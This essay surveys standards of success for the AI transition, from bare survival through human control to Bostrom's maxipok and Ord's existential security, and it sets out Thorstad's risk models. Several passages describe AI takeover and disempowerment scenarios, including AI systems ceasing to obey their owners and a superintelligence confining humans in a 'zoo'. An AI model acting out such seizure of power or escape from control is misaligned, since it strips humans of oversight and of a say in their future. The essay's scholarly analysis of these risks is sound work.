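# Survival and human control as the standard of success for the AI transition

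## What a minimal standard of success asks for

A standard of success for the AI transition sorts the possible outcomes of building advanced AI into successes and failures. The AI transition is the period in which AI goes from a tool that people use for particular jobs to something that can do most of what people do, and perhaps much more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build generally capable systems, and many researchers think the result could kill everyone or leave people with no say in what happens afterwards.

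Under a minimal standard, an AI transition succeeds if humans survive and do not lose power over their future for good (permanent disempowerment), whatever else happens. Most of the controversy is about that last clause, because a transition that leads to poverty, war and mass unemployment could still count as a success.

### What kind of thing a standard is

People easily confuse a standard of success with a forecast, which gives the odds of an outcome. Two people can hold the same standard even if one puts the chance of human extinction at 1 percent and the other puts it at 99 percent, just as two doctors can agree on what recovery would be while disagreeing about a patient's chances. A standard also differs from a plan, which describes a way to achieve success, such as a treaty, a pause in development, or better methods of alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend).

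Confusing a standard of success with a theory of the good does more damage. A theory of the good ranks possible futures, and may specify how much better one is than another. A standard only sets how high in that ranking a future must be to count as a success. Someone with firm and detailed views about what makes a future wonderful may still set the standard near the bottom for practical reasons, so one can't infer much about a person's values from the standard they defend.

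### The failures it refers to

Extinction means that no humans are left. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes how this could happen without malice. Somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. A war that destroyed civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe if nobody ever rebuilt it. Bostrom's 2002 definition mentioned only life's "potential", while *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) refers to its potential for desirable development. That change brings a value judgement into the definition, so anyone who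 applies the term now needs at least a rough view of which futures are desirable.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. For example, it would be a takeover if the AI systems running the world's armies, factories and banks stopped obeying their owners and nobody could make them obey. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of people who would die as a separate question. The answer depends partly on whether killing large numbers of people would help AI systems win or keep power.

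Human disempowerment means that humans lose power over their own lives or over the course of civilisation, either to AI systems or to a few other people. This can happen without a takeover. Companies and governments might, for example, hand one decision after another to AI because it decides faster and more cheaply, until no person can alter the result. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes the abstract of a paper in which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even incremental gains in AI capability pose a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. The main reason they give is that machines would become more competitive than humans in almost every role in society.

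Writers differ on whether "disempowerment" includes extinction. Dung, in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI*, counts extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment. Bales distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and treats extinction as a separate but related matter. Separating the two is better here, since people can lose all their power and still go on living for a very long time.

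Lock-in is civilisation entering a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an example in a scenario named after Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A global surveillance state makes people keep one another in check, nobody can change its rules, and it lasts for many millennia. Duration matters a great deal to how writers in this field classify disasters. Bostrom called a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade extremely horrible, but he classed it as an "endurable" risk, only because humanity could eventually recover. If the same regime were permanent, it would plausibly meet his definition of an existential disaster.

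### The bars from lowest to highest

With these terms in hand, one can line up the tests that people have in mind when they say that survival, or survival and a little more, would be enough:

1. Some people survive.
2. Humanity survives as a species.
3. Humanity survives and stays in control of its future.
4. No existential catastrophe happens.
5. Existential risk falls to a low level and stays there.

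The minimal success standard sits at the third bar. (Who has to hold the control for "humanity" to hold it is a real difficulty, and the list glosses over it.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, gave the best-known statement of the lowest bar in 2022. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a "pivotal" task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people. By a pivotal task he means one large enough to stop anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. Read literally, his condition allows up to a billion certain deaths and an almost fifty percent chance that everyone dies. A few lines later he expresses the same attitude without numbers: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

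Yudkowsky sets the bar there because he thinks practically all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain death for everybody to anything less than that. A team that had come so far, he holds, could probably push the chance under 5 percent with only slightly more effort. His bar is a condition on one system doing one job, whereas the other bars judge how the whole transition turns out, so it should not be read as his picture of an acceptable future. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a page titled *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* The page answers that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, and that most of the unlikely scenarios in which it doesn't would still be catastrophically bad for humanity.

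An outcome meets the first bar but not the second when the survivors are too few or too scattered to sustain a population. An example is several thousand people who survive in shelters but die out within a generation or two.

The gap between the second bar and the third is wider, as the example of pandas shows. Pandas in a well-run reserve are in no danger of extinction. Their keepers feed them, treat their illnesses and find them mates, and their numbers may even grow. But the pandas have no say in how large the reserve is or whether it will exist next year, and everything they have depends on the keepers continuing to want pandas. In Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, humans are in the same position, so they pass the second bar but fail the third. A superintelligence uses a trivial share of its resources to keep at least a minimal breeding population of people as an entertaining curiosity, much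 as people keep endangered pandas in zoos. Tegmark adds that people design zoos to please humans more than pandas, so people in a human zoo should expect less fulfilling lives than they could have had.

Tegmark describes a second route to the same zoo, which nobody has to intend. Well-meaning designers build an AI with the goal of keeping at least a billion humans safe and happy. The AI becomes superintelligent and confines people to a large, pleasant enclosure, where it supplies food, medicine, virtual reality and recreational drugs. It uses the rest of the Earth, and of the cosmos, for other purposes. People survive, as the designers asked, but the designers would also have had to specify that people should go on making decisions.

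Such a future fails the third bar whether or not its people are miserable. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary of Tegmark's scenarios written for the Future of Life Institute, describes the humans in Zookeeper as lamenting their fate. In Benevolent Dictator, an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and everybody knows it, but most people think this is a good thing. Both worlds fail because the third bar is about who decides.

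The fourth bar is more demanding than its name suggests. Suppose people keep control and use it to halt technological progress for good, somewhat above today's level, and humanity lives out its time on Earth in freedom and comfort. This outcome meets the third bar but not the fourth. Bostrom classes such "plateauing" as a form of permanent stagnation, one of his four classes of existential risk, because a civilisation with technology close to the feasible maximum could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and this one never will. His rule of thumb for altruists is to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", by which he means one that meets the fourth bar, a much higher standard than "OK" usually implies.

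The order of the bars isn't perfectly strict. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the species *Homo sapiens*, on the ground that the boundaries of a biological species may not correspond to anything of value. In Descendants, another of Tegmark's scenarios, every human receives a robotic child who learns from them and adopts their values, and the human population, well treated to the end, dwindles to nothing under a one-child policy. If the robots went on to build a civilisation worth having, the transition would arguably clear the fourth bar despite failing the three below it. People who care about *Homo sapiens* in particular will reject that result and others will accept it, because they disagree about what the standard is supposed to protect.

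The fifth bar concerns how likely a catastrophe was, rather than whether one happened, because a civilisation can avoid catastrophe by luck. Bostrom uses "risk" to mean the probability that a reasonable observer would assign on the available evidence. His example is an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Somebody who walks in and comes out unhurt has still run the risk. A world that built superintelligence without knowing whether it could be controlled, and happened to avoid catastrophe, would be in the same position, and in a worse one if it had to repeat the gamble every few years. The fifth bar requires existential risk to be low and to stay low for the long term, a condition the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security.

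### Why anyone would set the bar low

The case for a minimal standard usually begins with urgency. Yudkowsky thinks that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a serious failure would leave nobody to try again. He also thinks they have a deadline, because several other developers will be able to destroy the world within about two years of the leading developer gaining that power. Someone who believes this has little attention to spare for the details of utopia. Another reason is that philosophers disagree about what makes a future valuable (Bostrom expressly declines to settle which theory is right), and people who survive and stay in control can keep working on the question. A minimal standard may also be easier to agree on. In May 2023 some of the most influential figures in technology signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from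 AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Campanella 2024). According to a later edition of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, hundreds of scientists endorsed it. The statement leaves open what should happen after humanity survives, and it probably would not have drawn so many signatures if it had specified this.

The main objection is that a bar this low would pass futures that are tyrannical, empty of anything worthwhile, or full of suffering.

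## Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The fourth bar is avoiding existential catastrophe. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a corresponding rule for choosing what to do, called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without such a catastrophe. Someone following maxipok compares policies only by the probability of catastrophe under each. Suppose building AI slowly under heavy policing gives a 90 percent chance of an OK outcome, while building it faster gives 89 percent but would make the OK futures twice as good. Someone following maxipok would choose the slow route, because all OK outcomes count the same under the rule.

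Bostrom described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that it aims for a good enough outcome instead of the best one. People should make the probability of such an outcome as high as they can. He distinguished the rule from maximin, which picks the action with the best worst case. The worst case is much the same whatever anyone does, because a change in the physical state of empty space could already be spreading towards Earth from a remote galaxy and would destroy everything on arrival. Maximin then favours whatever brings the most benefit before the end, which implies that everyone should enjoy themselves now. Maxipok avoids this result because improving the odds of a good enough outcome still matters when the worst case does not change.

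Bostrom defends treating all OK outcomes alike, which may seem careless, by arguing that any of them would be enormously better than a catastrophe.

### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many potential lives are lost through delay. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support people, so each year before it does so, the lives it could have supported are lost. He put the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³ stars. If a computer built around each star can perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. At roughly a century per life, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, his lower estimate assumes 10 billion biological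 humans around an average star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of hastening colonisation, even though bringing it forward by one second seems to be among the best things they could do. Haste only affects when colonisation starts, whereas a catastrophe would prevent it altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now will probably shift the start by years or decades at most. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

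Bostrom states the figure without the working, but one can reconstruct it in a few lines. Let the usable future last T years, let each year of it be worth v, and let p be the probability that humanity gets there. The expected value of the future, meaning its value multiplied by the chance of obtaining it, is

p × v × T

Now suppose that a safety measure raises the probability by Δ but delays the start by d years. The end date stays where physics puts it, so the delay removes d years of value, and the expected value becomes

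(p + Δ) × v × (T − d)

The measure breaks even when these two amounts are equal, which happens when

d = Δ × T / (p + Δ)

If T is one billion years and Δ is 0.01, Δ × T is 10 million years. Since the probability p + Δ can't exceed 1, the break-even delay is at least 10 million years. If the chance of survival rose from 50 to 51 percent, the break-even delay would be nearly 20 million years.

Because v cancels out, the choice between speed and safety doesn't depend on how many people a star can support or whether simulated minds count, which are the most speculative parts of the paper. The length of the good future, T, still matters. If that future lasted only a thousand years and survival was already likely, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify only about ten years of delay, and a ten-year pause in AI development would be a hard choice. The calculation also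 assumes that the future is safe once it has begun, an assumption that the philosopher David Thorstad drops in his model of recurring risk. And it counts every year equally, however distant. Bostrom thinks the conclusion can still hold if later years are discounted somewhat, provided that a significant part of what matters keeps accumulating.

Bostrom's comparison of existential risk reduction with ordinary good works again involves huge numbers. His deliberately modest 2013 estimate leaves out space travel and digital minds. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. One may well distrust an argument in which such a tiny probability outweighs so many certain lives, and Bostrom concedes in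 a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value this way. His comparison between safety and a few years of delay is the stronger half of his case because it doesn't need such tiny probabilities.

(The title of the 2003 paper has drifted in use. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for what extinction would cost, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

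### A rule of thumb for impersonal concern

Bostrom recommends maxipok to people who act out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He calls it a rule of thumb at best, because preventing existential catastrophe is clearly not the only moral end. It is meant for setting priorities among altruistic projects, not for questions such as whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. Bostrom thinks altruism is scarce and that people waste much of it on projects that mainly make them feel good. Work on existential risk gives less of that feeling because the catastrophe hasn't yet hurt anyone.

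The priority given to preventing extinction depends heavily on the word "impersonal". In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom also considers a person-affecting view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, the lives that extinction would prevent are no loss. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the cosmic future, extinction is bad because it would shorten about six billion lives by perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom considers that disaster similar in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't automatically come first.

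The answer changes again if some people alive today might survive to share in the cosmic future, for instance because someone finds a way to halt ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. Speed then matters as well as safety, because people who die of old age while others work on safety also miss that future.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) has since applied this kind of reasoning to AI. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and its models suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting from a person-affecting stance. Under maxipok, saving time alone would never justify that risk. Bostrom says in an opening note that he left the impersonal analysis for future work, and that other important factors affect which timeline would be best all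 things considered. He has therefore argued for both extreme patience and considerable haste, depending on whose interests he counts.

One can care about existential risk without being a utilitarian. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics about the future on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast shared project. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically shrink it. People may also owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. These views give a reason to prevent existential catastrophe, but they don't imply that preventing it outweighs nearly everything else. Critics of maxipok are often disputing that stronger claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for example, argues against making existential risk reduction the sole priority of altruists who give all times equal weight. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that the heuristic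 may be valuable even if "strong maxipok" is false.

### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

The rule's meaning depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction is the end of Earth-originating intelligent life before it reaches maturity. An engineered virus could cause it if the virus spread for a long time before showing symptoms and then killed nearly everyone infected. But Bostrom would count a civilisation as an existential success if it achieved a good part of what it could and died out only when the universe ran out of usable energy.

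In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. The halt to progress described earlier, with people living freely and comfortably on Earth, is one variety. Another is a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A war might destroy industry, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and oil. Bostrom also includes an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, though he thinks it would need a peculiar cause, strong enough to bring down civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone.

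In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the possible value can ever come about, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw. In Bostrom's example, machines replace biological people and build a very rich and capable civilisation, but they have no conscious experience, so arguably nobody is there to enjoy it. The flaw may also take time to show. A civilisation could start well but contain rival factions that are bound to drift into a race to colonise space, using up its resources just to stay ahead of one another.

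In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them, for example through an attack by hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks people today needn't plan for this class, because all they can do about it is make sure humanity reaches maturity with the best possible prospects.

Bostrom doesn't put a number on "dismal". A future with half the attainable value is probably OK, and one with a thousandth of it surely isn't, so OK outcomes may differ greatly in value. This makes little practical difference if the Dichotomy claim is right that hardly any likely futures fall between those two values.

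### The judgement of value inside the rule

An observer would need a theory of what makes life worthwhile to identify a flawed realisation, but not to establish that humanity had died out or stopped short of mature technology. Bostrom acknowledged this problem in 2002, when he called flawed realisations "shrieks" and wrote that one cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

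Bostrom gives the example of a transition to a highly advanced civilisation that goes smoothly but takes eighty years, with no breakthrough in extending life in the meantime. Almost everyone now alive would die before it was complete. Most people would call that a triumph, but it would be an existential disaster if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now. Bostrom adds in a note that, on this view, the 150,000 deaths that occur every day could already be part of such a disaster, but he leaves open whether the view is correct.

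Human nature raises a similar difficulty. Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing people from transforming their own biology might be an existential catastrophe, but someone who wants to preserve human nature might see the same ban as a great success. He also allows that a mature civilisation could count as flawed if it leaves wild animals to suffer and helping them matters enough. Two people who adopt maxipok can therefore still disagree about whether a given future is OK, and the rule can't resolve their disagreement.

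The disagreement has limits. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. People dispute whether some cases count as democracies, but everyone can see that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy. He expects general agreement that a small population living in permanent misery in a wrecked ecosystem, while powerful technology went unused, would be a catastrophe.

### Keeping options open

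One response to uncertainty about values is to put off the choices that depend on them. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice available its option value. Bostrom thinks people may be badly confused about what would make the future good, and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. They can still preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability or leave little opportunity to use it, so people who disagree or are unsure about what is good share a reason to prevent one.

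Agreement wouldn't remove the need for caution. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but turned out to be badly flawed.

He says that to choose well, people would need much better knowledge and judgement, a greater ability to coordinate globally, and more technology and resources, and would have to gain these without corrupting their values. He thinks humanity should keep advancing rather than stay where it is until it is wiser. He compares the present to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and reach space, where it can coast for a very long time. He adds in a note that humanity would ideally even gain the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely event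 that long and careful deliberation favoured it.

This argument supports aiming for more than survival. Options are of little use to people who will never reconsider anything or who have lost the judgement to use them, so Bostrom wants humanity to have both great powers and "a propensity to use them wisely". Measures meant to protect options can also remove them. A world authority with enough surveillance to block every dangerous invention might prevent a catastrophe, but Bostrom warns that without adequate safeguards it would create a serious risk of permanent repression.

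### What "potential" means

Even people who agree on what is valuable can classify the same event differently, because "potential" has several meanings. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023 working paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024), Greaves tests these meanings on a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that somebody overthrows it.

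If humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, because a wonderful future is still possible. Greaves rejects this reading because it would hardly count even extinction as a loss of potential, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly.

The takeover is a catastrophe if potential means expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a flourishing future is worth 100, the dictatorship 2, and immediate, painless extinction 0, which is the baseline Greaves uses. Suppose also that humanity's prospects were worth 80 before the takeover. If the chance of overthrowing the regime is 1 percent, they are worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 afterwards, or about 3, a loss of about 96 percent. Greaves says one might require a loss of 90 percent before calling an event an existential catastrophe, but that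 50 percent would also be reasonable. Whether a milder case counts depends on the threshold. If the chance of overthrowing the regime were 30 percent, the loss would be about 61 percent, which meets the 50 percent threshold but not the 90 percent one.

Potential could also mean the value to expect if humanity acts as well as it can. If the regime would fall as soon as enough people refused to obey it, humanity's potential in this sense would survive the takeover almost intact. Greaves objects that people worry about permanent dictatorships because they don't expect humanity to act that well.

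She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value, but she also takes seriously a definition based on the value that an event actually turns out to destroy. On that definition nobody can be sure how to classify the takeover while the regime lasts. If rebels eventually win, it was never an existential catastrophe, and the world may still have an OK outcome. On an expected-value definition the takeover was a catastrophe when it happened, and Greaves suggests describing the rebels' victory as an "existential eucatastrophe", an equally large change for the better. (Her preferred definition requires a *permanent* loss of expected value, and whether a world that escapes meets it depends on whether "permanent" refers to the forecast or to the result.)

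In another of Greaves's cases, "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they then discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value collapses, so a definition based only on how an event changes that estimate would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the event causes. The discovery doesn't cause the lock-in, so it is only evidence of a catastrophe that happened when the regime took over.

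An outcome can arguably be OK in Bostrom's sense after humans are gone, as with the robotic children in Tegmark's Descendants scenario. Greaves notes that even if AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

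## Existential security as the bar

An outcome is OK in Bostrom's sense only if no existential catastrophe ever happens, so people who had just come through the AI transition couldn't yet know whether their outcome was OK. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) proposes the fifth bar, existential security, which means that existential risk is low and stays low. People could reach this goal at a definite time.

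Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a permanent tyranny would not meet his definition of existential security even if it made extinction impossible.

### Ord's three stages

Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future to aim for, and then act on the answer. People who are safe can take their time deciding what they want and can still correct mistakes.

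*What is existential security*, a forum essay that collects the relevant passages of the book, divides the first stage into two tasks, preserving humanity's potential by getting through the dangers of the next few decades and protecting it by building lasting safeguards. Ord compares this to fighting the latest fire and then making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. With AI, stopping one dangerous system would preserve humanity's potential, while an institution that could reliably find and stop such systems for centuries would protect it. Ord doesn't think people need to foresee every future risk, as long as they take each new one seriously from the start.

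### Why surviving one danger is not enough

If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting n years would be 0.999ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 1,000 years but only about 0.005 percent for 10,000. A civilisation could handle superintelligence well and still be almost certain to fail later, even if the risk looked low in any given year.

Ord makes the same point with a risk of 1 percent per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The risks of all future centuries would then add up to no more than 10 percent. Ord describes this total as a risk budget for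 the whole future, which each generation must spend carefully.

Risk doesn't have to keep falling if it is low enough. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year would add up to only about 1 percent over a trillion years. Ord thinks a continual fall may be easier than it sounds, because work done once, such as founding a good institution, can lower risk in many later centuries. Humanity might also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

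Lasting security also matters to Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the claim concerns cumulative risk, the risk of catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century can't exceed about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. The reduction Bostrom calls small may therefore require risk per century to fall to about a hundred-thousandth of its present level.

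### Thorstad's model of recurring risk

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a model that Ord devised to ask how much it is worth to get through the present century. Let each century that humanity survives have value v, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving this century, (1 − r)² of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is

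v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth 4v. Suppose somebody removes this century's risk entirely but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Every term loses one factor of (1 − r), and the total rises to v/r, or 5v. The gain is v, the value of one century, because the people saved this century face the same danger in the next. The gain would also be v if r were 1 percent, since the future's value would rise from 99v to 100v.

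In this model, halving existential risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth less when risk is high, because the future it protects is shorter. Thorstad also considers the case where later centuries are more valuable. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 49,950v when r is 0.2 percent but only 4.5v when r is 20 percent.

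He also considers an action that lowers risk in every future century. Permanently cutting the risk per century from 20 percent to 2 percent would be an extraordinary achievement, but in the basic model it adds only 45v. A civilisation with a 2 percent risk per century is still far from existential security.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, this century and the later ones are together worth 10,000v. An 80 percent chance of that is worth 8,000v, so removing this century's risk adds 2,000v. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis", after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, for the idea that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level.

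The fall in risk has to come soon and be very large. The table gives the value that *High risk, low reward* assigns to a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20 percent per century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
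| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy their remaining days.

The model is consistent with using existential security as a standard. If anything, it supports Ord's view that surviving one danger achieves little unless risk then stays low. It casts doubt on the claim that helping humanity through the next few decades has astronomical value, because that claim holds only if humanity can reach existential security afterwards.

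### Whether the perils will end

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals stay much the same, and better institutions could help. Thorstad replies that this is too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's population has reason to care about that 5 percent, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent a catastrophe. Institutions that represent future generations could make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

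Another argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic growth model, in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, risk then rises for a while before falling towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption drives the risks people fear most. Engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology, as do some safety measures, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also steer one towards Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, whereas each country would prefer to let others pay for the world's safety.

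Space settlement would protect humanity from a disaster confined to one planet, but Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with about 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would fail to deal with a colony on Mars. Distance between stars might give people years of warning, but only after many millennia of settlement. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's earlier forum post, one reader replied that a colony would have airlocks and close monitoring, and would probably hear about a pandemic before it arrived. Thorstad agreed that colonies would help with many catastrophes, but was less sure about a virus designed to infect everyone before it activated. The case for space settlement is stronger against pandemics and nuclear war than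 against hostile AI.

Protective AI seems to me the most promising of these routes, but *High risk, low reward* leaves it aside because, Thorstad says in a note, it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once, and that a benign superintelligence might then remove the other risks permanently. A comment on the forum post adds that any later hostile AI would face a friendly one with a head start. Another comment lists further protections, including cheap detection of dangerous pathogens and AI police that could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Its writer thinks humanity is more than 50 percent likely to reach such a robust state.

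The single-trial argument is strongest if the first superintelligence settles who holds power. If many companies and governments build powerful systems over several decades, each new system could be another trial. Permanent protection would also require the protective AI to stay aligned as its surroundings changed. A world guarded by an AI that nobody could overrule might meet the fifth bar, existential security, but fail the third because humans would not be in control.

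### How likely the hypothesis has to be

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), argues that the time of perils hypothesis needn't be probable to matter. In the example above, removing this century's risk is worth about 21v if there is a 1 percent chance that risk will fall after this century and a 99 percent chance that removing it adds only v. If the later risk would instead be one in a million per century, the same 1 percent chance makes removing this century's risk worth about 2,000v.

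Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that even a 1 percent probability needs an argument. The hypothesis combines the claims that risk is startlingly high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Countless rival stories about the far future are possible, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. His example is a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He adds that someone who repeatedly assigns small probabilities without argument, first about risk, then population, then ethics, must multiply them together and may end up with little value left.

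Chappell replied in the comments that his point was about how expected value works. An earlier version of Thorstad's argument called the hypothesis "probably false", which isn't enough to show that its expected stakes are low. Chappell is right, but his point doesn't establish what probability to use. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the hypothesis adds only 0.2v in the example where risk falls to 0.01 percent, and 20v in the example where it falls to one in a million.

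There is some reason to think the probability is well above that of the endless carols. Humanity could hardly have survived for hundreds of thousands of years at a risk of 20 percent per century, so if risk is that high today, it must have risen recently, and it can change again. One commenter on the 2022 post questioned this inference because, if large changes are rare, the present danger may well persist.

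Long survival would also be evidence that the risk was lower than assumed. Another commenter compared humanity to a sports team that people expect to win 30 percent of its games. If the team wins more than half, it was probably better than they thought, and they should expect it to keep winning. Likewise, a civilisation that lasts 79 centuries probably faced a risk below 20 percent per century, so the risk in its 80th century is probably below 20 percent too.

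This makes a long future more likely, but it doesn't make reducing risk correspondingly more valuable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that humanity faces a permanent risk of 20 percent per century, and otherwise it is already safe. The future is worth a great deal on average, but nearly all of that value comes from the case where there is no risk to remove. In the dangerous case, getting through this century still adds only v. Reducing risk is very valuable only if the same scenario includes both the danger and a long future.

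A commenter on Chappell's post suggested a middle case in which risk falls roughly in proportion to the number of centuries survived. For example, it might be 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. The expected number of centuries is then infinite if nothing else ever ends the future, but only about 58 of them fall within the first billion years. Over that period, removing this century's risk adds about 15v, or about 10 million v if the value of a century also grows in proportion to time. The astronomical case can therefore hold without a sudden fall in risk, provided that the future keeps getting better. Humanity would still not be secure in Ord's sense, because its chance of an eventual catastrophe would approach 100 percent.

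### The long reflection

Ord wants humanity, once it is secure, to work out what would be worth achieving before doing anything it can't undo. MIRI's proposed stable period has a similar purpose. *The Precipice* acknowledges that galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, but describes the relative loss as rather slow, so a few centuries of thought would forfeit very little of what is available.

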